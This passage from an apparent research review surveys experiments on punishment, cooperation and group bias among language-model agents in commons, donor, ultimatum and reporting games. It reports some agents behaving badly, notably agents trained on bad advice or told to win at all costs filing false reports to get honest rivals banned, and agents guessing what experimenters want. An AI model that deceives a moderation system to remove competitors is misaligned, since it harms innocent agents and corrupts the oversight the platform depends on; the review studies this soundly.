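Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs in each condition. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 groups often lasted all 50 rounds and survived significantly longer than groups of any other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups lasted about 30 rounds whatever attitude they started with. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B did not differ significantly from those two, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B did worse. The choice of model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival time, and the starting attitude for only 2 percent.

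In the harsh lake, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o groups lasted longer if they started out altruistic. Groups of the smaller models overfished and collapsed early whether or not they started out altruistic.

Survival time is an imperfect measure of cooperation, because a run can also end when agents fish too little. Some altruistic groups of the smaller models starved even though the lake was rich. DeepSeek-R1 may have done better because it found a workable limit sooner. In the policies that Gupta and colleagues print, DeepSeek-R1 reached a limit of 0.6 by round 10, and GPT-4o reached it only by round 30. Only one of those policies, from DeepSeek-R1's last round, mentions penalties.

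### What happened without punishment

Gupta and colleagues changed or removed punishment only in groups of simple programs that follow fixed rules. Each program has a set probability of inspecting another at random, and a further probability of punishing it if its catch exceeds the agreed limit. When they switched punishment off after round 15, cooperation broke down and the stock ran out sooner. At moderate growth rates, groups generally survived longer with heavier penalties, though the improvement was not steady.

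With the language models, they left punishment in place and removed other parts of the game. In some runs the agents could not vote on a shared policy, and in others they could not learn from more successful villagers. The averages cover GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B:

| Version | Average survival (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Voting, but no learning from others | 27.1 |
| Learning from others, but no voting | 17.6 |
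| Neither | 16.2 |
| All versions combined | 21.0 |

A shared policy therefore seems to help more than seeing who is doing well, although this depends on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models averaged 32.3.

The 2026 conference version reports the same experiments, and in it Gupta and colleagues still write that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation across different language models. Their evidence for punishment comes only from the rule-following programs. The researchers do not report how often the language models punished anyone, and a fair test would need a comparison group of language models that cannot punish.

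### Laws that fine and exile

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, comes closer to such a test and uses newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish a round. In some runs they can also write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. A law can limit catches, fine agents, move savings between them or exile a member. Every law that passes runs automatically, so no agent has to spend its own resources to enforce it.

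When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that reached the end with nobody starving rose from 52.5 percent without laws to 75 percent with them. The evidence for this increase is weak because it loses statistical significance after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. The increase also can't be credited to punishment, since almost half of the proposed laws set catch limits and many others shared out resources.

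In the harshest version, the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents. Only 1 of 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and none of the groups without laws did. Agents often proposed exile but rarely voted for it. Across all versions, 16.9 percent of proposed laws had a preview that named the agents to be removed, and 1.6 percent of those laws passed.

Rehm then put one exile law to a vote many times while changing its details. Approval was 8.3 percent when the law would remove a named agent at once, and 54.7 percent when it would remove an unnamed agent in a later round. These votes don't measure willingness to punish, because the agent facing exile may have done nothing wrong and the group may only want one fewer agent to feed.

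Telling voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning cut approval for exiling another agent by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the exiled agent would die cut it by only 10. The voters may have cared about fair procedure, or they may simply have followed the rule in the prompt, since the proposed law met none of the stated conditions.

### The donor game

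*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early and influential experiment on punishment over several generations of agents. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all 2024 models, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

Twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In each round the program pairs them up, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give. The recipient receives twice that amount. If a donor with 10 units gives 5, the recipient gains 10 and the pair is 5 units richer, but the donor would have kept more by giving nothing. The roles switch every round.

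Generosity can benefit an agent only through its reputation. Before deciding, the donor learns what share of its resources the recipient gave in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. A donor can then give less to an agent that was stingy with others. This mild punishment leaves the donor with more resources. Vallinder and Hughes wanted to prevent agents from repaying each other directly, so they designed the pairings to avoid repeat meetings. But an agent has only 11 possible partners for 12 rounds, so it must meet at least one of them twice.

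Strategies pass from one generation to the next as text. Before the first game, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy, such as giving 40 percent at first and then roughly matching what others have given. After the game, the six agents with the most units stay. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own modified strategies. This continues for ten generations.

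Only Claude agents became richer over the generations. In the published abstract, Vallinder and Hughes chart the average final resources in each run on scales that reach 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. Two of the five Claude runs failed to build up cooperation. First-generation agents in those runs gave an average of 44 and 47 percent of their resources, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum of early generosity, though five runs are too few to locate a threshold.

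### The option to punish

In a second version, a donor could also spend *x* units to remove 2*x* from the recipient. The prompt included a note that others might punish the agent too. Such punishment is close to third-party punishment, because the donor usually knows only how the recipient treated someone else.

| | Share of encounters with punishment | Change in final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Increase |
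| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large decrease |

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use punishment to reach higher scores and that the other two models cannot. Punishment didn't help Gemini because its agents used it in about one encounter in seven, and every unit they spent on it destroyed two more.

Claude's result is harder to attribute to punishment. Six pairs played 12 rounds twice per generation, for ten generations in each of five runs, which makes 7,200 encounters. At a rate of 0.06 percent, there were about four punishments in the whole experiment. So few fines can hardly have disciplined many free riders, and most Claude agents were never fined.

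The threat of punishment could still have mattered, because every agent read that others might punish it. Vallinder and Hughes could have tested this by warning agents about punishment without letting any of them use it. Three of five Claude runs succeeded without the option to punish and more did with it, but the increase could also be due to chance, because the runs varied greatly in both versions. Vallinder and Hughes describe the increase as "substantial" in one place and as apparent and modest in another.

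Agents also have a selfish reason to punish. They are told in the prompt that the best-performing half will survive, so an agent near the cutoff can gain by pushing a rival below it. An agent punishing for this reason would fine a generous rival as readily as a stingy one. Vallinder and Hughes do not report whom Gemini's agents punished, so it is unclear whether those agents were enforcing a norm or competing.

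### What follow-up work found

A rise in cooperation over generations may depend little on which agents survive. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make every strategy it rewrites slightly more generous, cooperation will rise even when survival is random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule this out.

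Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added the missing comparison with random survival, though in a setting without punishment. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems, and mutated copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. When wrong answers led to fines, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. When the program removed agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. The second increase was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it is large enough to show why an evolutionary experiment needs a version with random survival.

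The ranking also changes with newer models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which successful strategies spread through groups of 12. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models tested, whereas OpenAI's model had come last in the donor game. The paper notes an apparent conflict with *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which studied much larger populations and found that newer models made group outcomes worse. The two studies also differ in how strategies spread, so either that or population size could explain the disagreement. Because these findings concern cooperation, they don't show whether newer models would use a punishment option better than Gemini 1.5 Flash did.

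### Boyd and Richerson's model at a restaurant

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed mathematically in 1992 how punishment can survive in a population even though it lowers the punisher's own payoff. In their model, members of a group first cooperate or defect. They can then give up *k* of their own payoff to reduce someone else's by *p*, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, took four strategies from this model:

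| Strategy | Cooperates? | Punishes? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-going cooperator | Always | Never |
| Cooperator-punisher | Always | Defectors |
| Moralist | Always | Defectors, and anyone who fails to punish |
| Reluctant cooperator | Only after punishment | Never |

Moralists can solve the second-order dilemma because they also punish cooperators who don't punish defectors. Suppose a group of four contains a defector, two moralists and an easy-going cooperator. Punishing someone takes *k* = 1 from the punisher and *p* = 3 from the one punished. By not punishing the defector, the easy-going cooperator saves 1 but loses 6, because both moralists punish it, so even a selfish member would do better to punish. If the two moralists were ordinary cooperator-punishers, the easy-going cooperator would save 1 and lose nothing, and leaving punishment to others would spread.

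The enforced behaviour need not be useful. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) summarises Boyd and Richerson's result as showing that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, and that which one a group ends up enforcing depends on historical accident.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues recast the model as a diner's dilemma, in which people who have agreed to split a bill choose between a budget meal and a premium one. Each diner prefers the premium meal, and the others pay most of the extra cost. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B played ten rounds in two groups of four. The prompt gave each agent one of the four strategies. After each round, agents could scold those who had ordered the premium meal, and moralists could then scold those who had not joined in.

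A formula decided how strategies spread. After each meal, the program compares an agent's payoff with that of another agent chosen at random. The agent adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)),

where *d* is the other agent's payoff minus its own. If the other agent earned 3 more, the probability is 95 percent. If both earned the same, it is still 50 percent.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried two starting populations, each under three arrangements for the cost of punishment. The ratios in the table compare the target's loss with the punisher's cost:

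| Reluctant cooperators at the start | Model sets the costs | 3:1 | 6:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | Took over by the second meal | Gave way to a mix of moralists and cooperator-punishers | Gave way to moralists alone |
| 3 of 8 | Became dominant | Gave way to moralists alone | Gave way to a shifting mix of both |

The reluctant cooperators disappeared under either fixed ratio but took over when the prompt did not set the costs. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that the model chose penalties too small to outweigh the gain from a premium meal, but do not report the amounts. The model also calculated the payoffs, so arithmetic errors could have contributed.

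The table gives no evidence that harsher penalties favour moralists, who took over at 6:1 in one population and at 3:1 in the other. Once nobody orders the premium meal, nobody needs to punish, so moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same. Agents then switch between the two strategies with 50% probability, and in a population of eight, one strategy can easily disappear by chance. Each cell describes a single simulation, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

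### Assigned and chosen punishment

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that the agents ordered according to their strategies 100 percent of the time and punished almost as reliably. Llama 3 70B could therefore understand and apply a rule about punishment. This does not show that the model is inclined to punish, because agents with the moralist strategy had instructions to do so, and the same model never punished under other instructions. The spread of moralists is not evidence of the model's inclinations either, since a formula selected the strategies.

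When an agent has no instructions about whether to punish, its choices are evidence of its own tendencies. Many experiments fall between this case and one where the agent is told what to do. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024), GPT-4 agents received scores for vengefulness and boldness, for example 5 and 6 out of 7, then decided whether to cheat and whom to punish. They punished most in groups with high scores for both, probably because bold agents cheat and give vengeful agents someone to punish. The amount of punishment therefore depended heavily on scores the researchers had chosen.

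The targets of punishment were less predictable. Anagnou and Salge report that in two of ten runs with very bold and vengeful agents, nearly everyone cheated, and the agents punished those who had punished cheating. No one had told them to defend cheating. Boyd and Richerson's result would also lead one to expect this, since punishment can sustain a harmful custom as well as a useful one.

The experiments differ in how much they left to the model:

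| | What the researchers assigned | What the model decided |
|---|---|---|
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Whether and whom to punish, and the costs in four of six simulations | The costs in the other two |
| *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* | Vengefulness and boldness scores | Whether to cheat, and whom to punish |
| Gupta and colleagues | An altruistic or selfish attitude, and a request to consider punishing violators | What counts as a violation, and whom to punish |
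| Vallinder and Hughes | The goal of ending with as many units as possible | Whether, whom and how heavily to punish |

Vallinder and Hughes left more unspecified than the other studies did, but they still told agents what to aim for. Anagnou and Salge argue that experiments that give a model a goal cannot show what it would treat as important without one. They propose comparing a model's behaviour under explicit payoffs with its behaviour under looser descriptions of the same situation. They also propose comparing a model before and after assistant training to find out where a tendency comes from.

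Inheritance makes the distinction even less clear. In the donor game, first-generation agents write their strategies without seeing anyone else's, but a tenth-generation agent that punishes may be following advice that has passed through nine rounds of selection and rewriting. The punishment rate in the first generation would therefore be the better measure of a model's own tendency, but Vallinder and Hughes report only one rate per model for the whole experiment.

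## Whether models punish AI agents and humans differently

In most of the games described so far, the prompt called the target of a fine a player or a participant and did not specify whether it was a human or an AI. An experimenter could test whether this matters by showing a model the same free rider twice, with the same contribution, record and price for a fine, and changing only the target label, which identifies the target as a human or an AI. Any reliable difference in how often the model punished would then be an effect of the label.

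No published public-goods, commons or third-party experiment with language models appears to have done this.

Research on people has already used this design. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with partners presented as a human, a rule-based AI or a language-model agent. An experimenter could replace those people with a model and let it pay to fine its partner. So far, the evidence on models comes from other games, most of which have no fines.

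### Rejecting offers from humans and from AI

The closest evidence comes from the ultimatum game, where a player who refuses an offer gives up money to punish the proposer. Araujo and Uhlig asked six models for the smallest share they would accept, and described the proposer as either "another artificial intelligence model" or "someone". They also varied the sum, from $10 to $10,000, and whether the model was playing for itself or advising a human user.

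A model that demands more from human proposers would punish more of their low offers. A positive number in the last column of the table therefore means the model was harsher on humans, and a negative number means it was harsher on AI.

| Model | Smallest acceptable share, average over all prompts | Change when the proposer is human and the model plays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 32B | 16.5% | +6.5 points |
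| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | −9.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | +43.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | −25.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | +0.3 |

Three models were harsher on humans and two were harsher on AI agents, while Mistral's difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 mini's difference is statistically significant but has little practical meaning, since the model accepted almost anything from humans and AI agents alike. The two largest differences were in Meta models and went in opposite directions.

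The size of the sum could reverse the effect within one model. In Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression, Llama 3.3 70B was slightly harsher on humans when the sum was $10, demanding about 7 percent from a human and 2 percent from an AI. When the sum was $10,000, it demanded almost nothing from a human and about 53 percent from an AI.

Even within a single model, the label's effect also depended on who would keep the money. When the models advised a human user, the 43-point gap in Llama 3.2 3B shrank to about 2 points and the 25-point gap in Llama 3.3 70B disappeared. Gemma went from demanding about 10 points less from humans to demanding about 8 points more.

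These figures are thresholds that the models stated in advance. No model saw an actual offer, so none had to turn down a specific sum of money. The prompts also varied more than the target's identity. A prompt that mentions "another" artificial intelligence model implies that the model being tested is also playing as an AI, but one that mentions "someone" does not. Each condition used only one wording, so the 50 repetitions measure how consistently a model answered that wording, not whether the label would have the same effect in a different one.

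Araujo and Uhlig give more prominence to a different result: models in the proposer's role usually offer humans more than they offer other AIs. When playing for themselves, four of the six models offered humans between 11 and 33 percentage points more, while Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B offered humans less. This does not show that models are lenient towards humans, because an offer comes before anyone has done anything wrong, and a generous one may only be a precaution against rejection.

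A model can be both more generous to humans and harsher on them. The DeepSeek model offered humans 20 points more and also demanded 6.5 points more from them. In all five models whose demands changed significantly with the label, offers changed in the same direction. This may be because the label affects how strongly a model associates the game with fair shares. A stronger association would raise both its offers and its demands.

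### Playing against another AI or a copy

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models in a public-goods game that they were playing either "another AI agent" or a model with their own name, so both labels described an AI. Two players each received 10 points in each of 20 rounds, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6 before they split it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B. Some were told to put collective welfare first, some to put their own payoff first, and some were given only the rules.

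In the first study, the label changed average contributions by up to about 4 points, and the direction depended on the instructions. When both players had selfish instructions, all four models gave 2.0 to 3.3 points more to a supposed copy of themselves. When both had collective instructions, all four gave the supposed copy 0.4 to 2.8 points less. When neither had a stated goal, the label changed contributions by at most about half a point.

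Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons and stopped reminding the models in every round whom they were facing, and the largest change fell to 1.3 points. In a third study, each model actually played against three copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions gave up to 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies, whereas it had given less in the first study.

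The experiment had no fines, and Long and Teplica leave human opponents to future work. Still, if instructions and reminders can change a label's effect on contributions this much, they could also change its effect on punishment. A study that used only one set of instructions could easily mistake the effect of those instructions for a general attitude towards AI.

### Taking points from another group

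Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, let models take points away from others, but nobody in the experiment had done anything wrong. They ran 64 agents on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. In the first condition, the agents belonged to two arbitrary groups. In the second, all 64 formed one group, and the researchers told them in the prompt that the members of the other group were human.

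Each agent chose one of 13 columns in a table, and each column assigned points to two other individuals. In the "double-penalty" table, favouring one's own group hurt the other group more than it helped one's own. These are five of its columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 4 | Column 7 | Column 10 | Column 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of own group | 12 | 6 | 0 | −9 | −21 |
| Member of other group | −21 | −9 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

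The average choice was column 4.67 when the other group consisted of agents and 6.73 when it consisted of humans. The second figure is almost the same as the average when both recipients came from the same group. Individual choices may have differed widely from these averages. In the examples that Wang and colleagues print from another table, one agent chose the neutral column 7 for two members of the same group and the extreme column 1 when the recipients came from different groups. An average of 4.67 would result if roughly four in ten agents chose column 1 and the rest chose column 7.

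GPT-4o mini therefore took fewer points from people it believed to be human. But the agents were not punishing anyone, because the recipients had broken no rule and the agents gave up nothing to take their points. The same choice gave points to a member of the agent's own group, so an agent might have wanted to help that member without wanting to harm the other recipient. The results from the other two tables favour this reading. The agents shifted furthest towards their own group, to column 2.84 on average, when each point gained for it took the fewest points from the other group.

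It is also doubtful that the agents treated their own group as AIs, because their prompts described them as boarding-school pupils with names, ages and interests. The comparison may therefore be between pupils in another arbitrary group and pupils whom the prompt explicitly called human, rather than between AIs and humans.

### How much a group label matters when giving has a cost

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that these allocations would predict costly punishment. Chen put agents from 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models into groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and asked them to divide 10 points between a member of their own group and a member of another. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the agent's own group member minus those given to the other member.

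When agents could keep no points for themselves, the group name alone produced strong favouritism in most of the OpenAI models. Among the twelve most affected, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once agents could keep points and so had to give some up to help anyone. For GPT-4o mini, the model that Wang and colleagues used, the effect fell from 2.7 to 1.5 points. In three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the effect was below half a point when agents could keep points.

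The agents responded more to others' past behaviour than to group names. When Chen gave agents false histories in which their own group had favoured the other group, all 15 OpenAI models did the same. In another history, a member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and an outsider had been generous. Eleven of the 15 models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the member of their own group. Agents in punishment games can normally see how the target has behaved, so a human or AI label might have little effect on the stronger models. However, "human" carries much more meaning than Chen's arbitrary group names, such as "Gold".

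Chen also found that 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave nothing to a member of their own group who was caught cheating. Several older models and o3 were 1 to 4.3 points more lenient towards a cheater from their own group than towards one from another group. On 14 of the models, at least 96 percent of agents gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly. Claude Haiku 4.5 always did so, but Sonnet 5.5 did so 12 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 never did.

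Neither response is costly punishment, because an agent that gives a cheater nothing can keep the points, and an agent that disavows a cheater gives up a point but takes none from the cheater. There was also no sign that agents were punished for switching groups, as their former group members treated them no worse.

### Whose answers models follow

Labeling other participants as AI or human can also change how much weight a model gives to what they say. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, after showing them seven participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4 percent when they were labeled as AI assistants and 11.8 percent when they were labeled as human. The increase for AI assistants was statistically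 significant, but the decrease for humans was not.

These rates do not measure punishment, because agreeing with someone doesn't reduce anyone's payoff. A model might trust other AIs more than it trusts humans on factual questions and still fine both equally for free riding, or even fine the AIs more if it expects them to know better.

The experiment raises a problem for punishment studies that don't label participants as AI or human. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may already assume unlabelled participants are human. If so, many punishment rates in earlier experiments could show how models treat players they assume are human, even though the models were playing against copies of themselves. Comparing an "AI" label with no label would then be much the same as comparing "AI" with "human", and comparing a "human" label with no label could show no difference.

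Reasoning may also reduce the effect of a label. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, the rate for unlabelled participants fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent, and the average effects of group membership across AI and human labels, model families and arbitrary colours were no longer significant. An experiment on punishment should therefore test models with and without reasoning.

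### What people consider appropriate

Models learn largely from human writing, so they might copy the way people treat unfair machines. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate the social appropriateness of 11 ways to divide £10. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating. They rated an equal split as most appropriate both for people and for language models acting on a person's behalf. But they rated eight of the 11 splits, including every one that favoured the divider, as less appropriate when a model made them.

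A second study asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it is to reject offers in the ultimatum game. Overall, they rated rejecting a language model's offer as more appropriate than rejecting a person's. This difference came from generous offers of six or more out of ten, and there was no reliable difference for low offers, where rejection would punish unfairness. They rated it about as appropriate for a language model to reject a person's offer as for another person to do so.

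If models followed these norms, they would punish unfair people and unfair machines about equally. People may behave differently, since Niszczota and Antoniou cite two experiments in which people were less willing to accept unfair offers from an AI. Findings on blame are also mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when both had made a mistake, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Human writing therefore gives models examples of both reactions.

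### What else a label changes

Even a perfectly matched comparison would leave the reason for a difference unclear, because the labels "human" and "AI" imply different things about a target, including how skilled it is. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the same of others, they all choose 0. Twenty-one of the models guessed significantly lower against AI opponents than against humans, and the median across these models was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs.

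Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but a simpler explanation is that the models expected AI players to reason further ahead. A model with that expectation might fine an AI free rider more, because it assumes the low contribution was deliberate, or less, because it expects a skilled player to understand the problem without a fine.

The target's needs also matter. A human may need the money, while an AI has no obvious use for points. A model that avoids causing hardship would spare the human, but one that fines in order to hurt the target might not fine the AI. If the AI is acting for someone, as in Niszczota and Antoniou's studies, the fine may fall on its owner, and the word "AI" in a prompt does not specify who would bear the loss.

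Labeling a player as human or AI also affects how a model predicts that player will respond to a fine. A person may feel ashamed and contribute more, or take revenge. An AI agent may have no memory of the fine in the next round, or it may adjust at once because it can calculate the gain. In a repeated game, a model that maximizes only its own payoff could therefore have good reason to treat humans and AI agents differently, even with no preference for either.

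A model may also hold back from fining a human because the fine could upset them, but fine an AI agent because it treats the agent as probably unable to be upset. Unlike differences in skill or future conduct, this difference is hard to remove from the comparison, because most people would regard the ability to suffer as part of what distinguishes a human from a machine.

Finally, developers train models to be considerate to people, so when an otherwise plain prompt stresses that one player is human, a model may infer that the experimenter wants to see consideration. Wang and colleagues similarly attribute their result to a norm about humans that overrides group favouritism. Their experiment cannot show whether the norm reflects concern for the human recipients or a guess about the expected answer.

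Long and Teplica found some direct evidence that models read meaning into such details. In 35 of 18,000 rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about "the human", usually meaning whoever was sending the prompts. It took the repeated rules as a hint that this person wanted it to reconsider its strategy. All of these remarks came from games where the prompt said the opponent was Claude Sonnet 4. Such remarks were rare, but a model could react to a hint without writing about it.

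### A design that would settle the question

A good experiment would have a program play the target, so that its contributions are identical under every label. The experimenter would label the target "human", "AI" or something arbitrary such as "Blue", or give it no label. The last two conditions would show whether an effect is specific to the labels "human" and "AI" or would occur with any label.

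The target would also have to behave well in some games. Suppose a model fines AI free riders 60 percent of the time and human free riders 40 percent. This looks like stricter enforcement against AI. But if it also fines full contributors 25 percent of the time when they are AI and 5 percent when they are human, it is simply harsher on AI whatever the AI does. If *P* is the punishment rate, the difference in enforcement is

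[*P*(AI, free rider) − *P*(AI, contributor)] − [*P*(human, free rider) − *P*(human, contributor)].

With these invented figures, the difference in enforcement is (60 − 25) − (40 − 5) = 0. The model responds to free riding equally strongly in both cases, but an AI would still have reason to object to the extra fines. Both the simple difference and the difference in enforcement are therefore worth reporting.

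Researchers can test several of the competing explanations by changing the game. A one-shot game with a stranger would remove the benefit of reforming the target. The prompt could say that every target had passed the same test on the rules, which would make skill less important. All points could go to the same charity, so that a human target would lose no more from a fine than an AI would. If a difference in punishment between the labels disappeared after one of these changes, that would suggest its cause.

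To test whether a model is merely being polite to humans, the experimenter could compare a prompt that includes the human or AI label in a routine list of details about every player with one that draws attention to the label. The experimenter could also let models reward players, since a polite model would probably reward human contributors more as well as fine human free riders less. The experimenter should repeat these tests with several wordings, because Araujo and Uhlig's results changed with the sum at stake and the model's role, and Long and Teplica's changed with the instructions.

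In a third-party game, the victim needs a label too. A model might fine an AI that takes from a human more than an AI that takes from another AI, because it wants to protect the human and not because it is strict with machines. Crossing two kinds of wrongdoer with two kinds of victim gives four cases:

| | Human victim | AI victim |
|---|---|---|
| Human wrongdoer | Human takes from human | Human takes from AI |
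| AI wrongdoer | AI takes from human | AI takes from AI |

Cells in the same column differ only in the wrongdoer, and cells in the same row differ only in the victim. If the model fined both kinds of wrongdoer equally, but fined both more when the victim was human, the victim's label would explain the difference.

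## Reports, bans and gossip in communities of agents

On a real platform, an agent that sees another cheating usually cannot fine it, but it can report the offender to whoever runs the platform, warn other agents, or refuse to deal with it. Two experiments from 2026 give agents these options. Researchers can look for similar behaviour outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026.

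### Reporting rivals to the platform

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, placed agents in three simulated settings for 15 rounds. In the first, 16 to 64 agents advertise products and are rewarded for votes from 64 simulated users, who each choose the post they like best. In the second, chatbots compete in pairs to give the better answer to a user's request and are rewarded for wins. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fish in a shared lake and are rewarded for their catch. Each setting has written rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries.

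An agent reports another by giving its number and a reason. Reporting is free, and an agent can report as many others as it likes in a round. Under the simplest rule, a single report bans the target, which earns nothing for the rest of the game. The remaining agents see a list of banned agents but not who reported them, so they can't take revenge on the reporter.

Half the agents in each run were "good" and half were "bad", and all ran on Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In the main comparison, the researchers trained the bad agents on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, and the good agents on good advice and secure code. None of this training concerned reporting. In other runs, they instead prompted the bad agents to win at all costs, sometimes adding a hint or an instruction to use reports against competitors.

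GPT-5 mini judged whether each report was accurate by reading the target's last three rounds, including its private reasoning, and looking for a broken rule. The bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones, and in the marketing and chatbot settings a much larger share of their reports were false. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate.

Ye and Steinhardt think the bad agents were reporting strategically. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, while a fisher gains most from the removal of those who overfish. Some of the agents' written reasoning supports this. One marketing agent reported a seller whose product seemed to compete directly with its own, and added that "it's always good to eliminate competition". This explanation fits the chatbots less well. Each pair has at most one winner, so banning a rival improves the others' chances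 only if that rival was better than average.

Under the simplest rule, good agents in the marketing and chatbot settings disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, when the bad agents were prompted to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the population within three rounds. A repeat of the main comparison with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern of false reports.

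Some reports that counted as false may have been correct. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, reread a sample of full transcripts and found that, among the agents GPT-5 mini had cleared, 13 percent of the marketing agents, 28 percent of the chatbots and 37 percent of the fishers had committed violations.

How often agents reported depended partly on reminders. In early chatbot tests, agents rarely reported anyone, even when an opponent's answer clearly broke the rules. Ye and Steinhardt therefore reminded agents, from the second round on, to consider whether their last opponent had done anything worth reporting. They also described reporting as "every agent's responsibility" in the prompt for all three settings.

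### Deciding which reports to act on

Ye and Steinhardt compared five methods of handling reports. The table gives each method's score for the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code. Random bans would score 1, and a higher score means that a method catches more rule-breakers for a given share of compliant agents banned by mistake.

| Rule | What follows a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
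|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | An immediate ban | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | A small model checks the target's recent actions and bans it if it finds a violation | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | The same check, but a rejected report gets the reporter banned | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | Reports count in proportion to the reporter's reputation, and a check follows when they reach a threshold | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
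| EscRepVote | The same, but each further false report does more damage to the reporter's reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Under RepVote, an agent with *v* accurate reports and *f* false ones has a reputation of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A newcomer starts at 2/3, which is also the threshold, so one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. Under RepVote, an agent can file two accurate reports for every false one and stay at 2/3 forever. EscRepVote prevents this by replacing *f* with 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*). An agent with four accurate reports and two false ones falls to 6/16, or about 0.38, and can no longer trigger a check alone. An agent would need 330 accurate reports to make up for ten false ones, compared with 20 under RepVote.

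Backfire did worse than random bans among the chatbots because it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes. But when prompts told the bad agents to abuse the reporting system, Backfire had the highest score in all three settings, because those agents filed so many false reports that they got themselves banned. Small differences between scores are not reliable, since EscRepVote scored 2.76 in marketing in one set of runs and 3.40 in another with the same settings.

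The scores measure which agents each rule removed, but not whether the threat of a ban made the remaining agents behave better, as the threat of fines did among Fehr and Gächter's students. A banned agent stops breaking rules because it can no longer act. The others learn that it has gone but not why, so they have little guidance on what to change. To measure deterrence, experimenters would need to compare how often the same kinds of agents break the rules with and without reporting.

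### Public judgments and refusals to help

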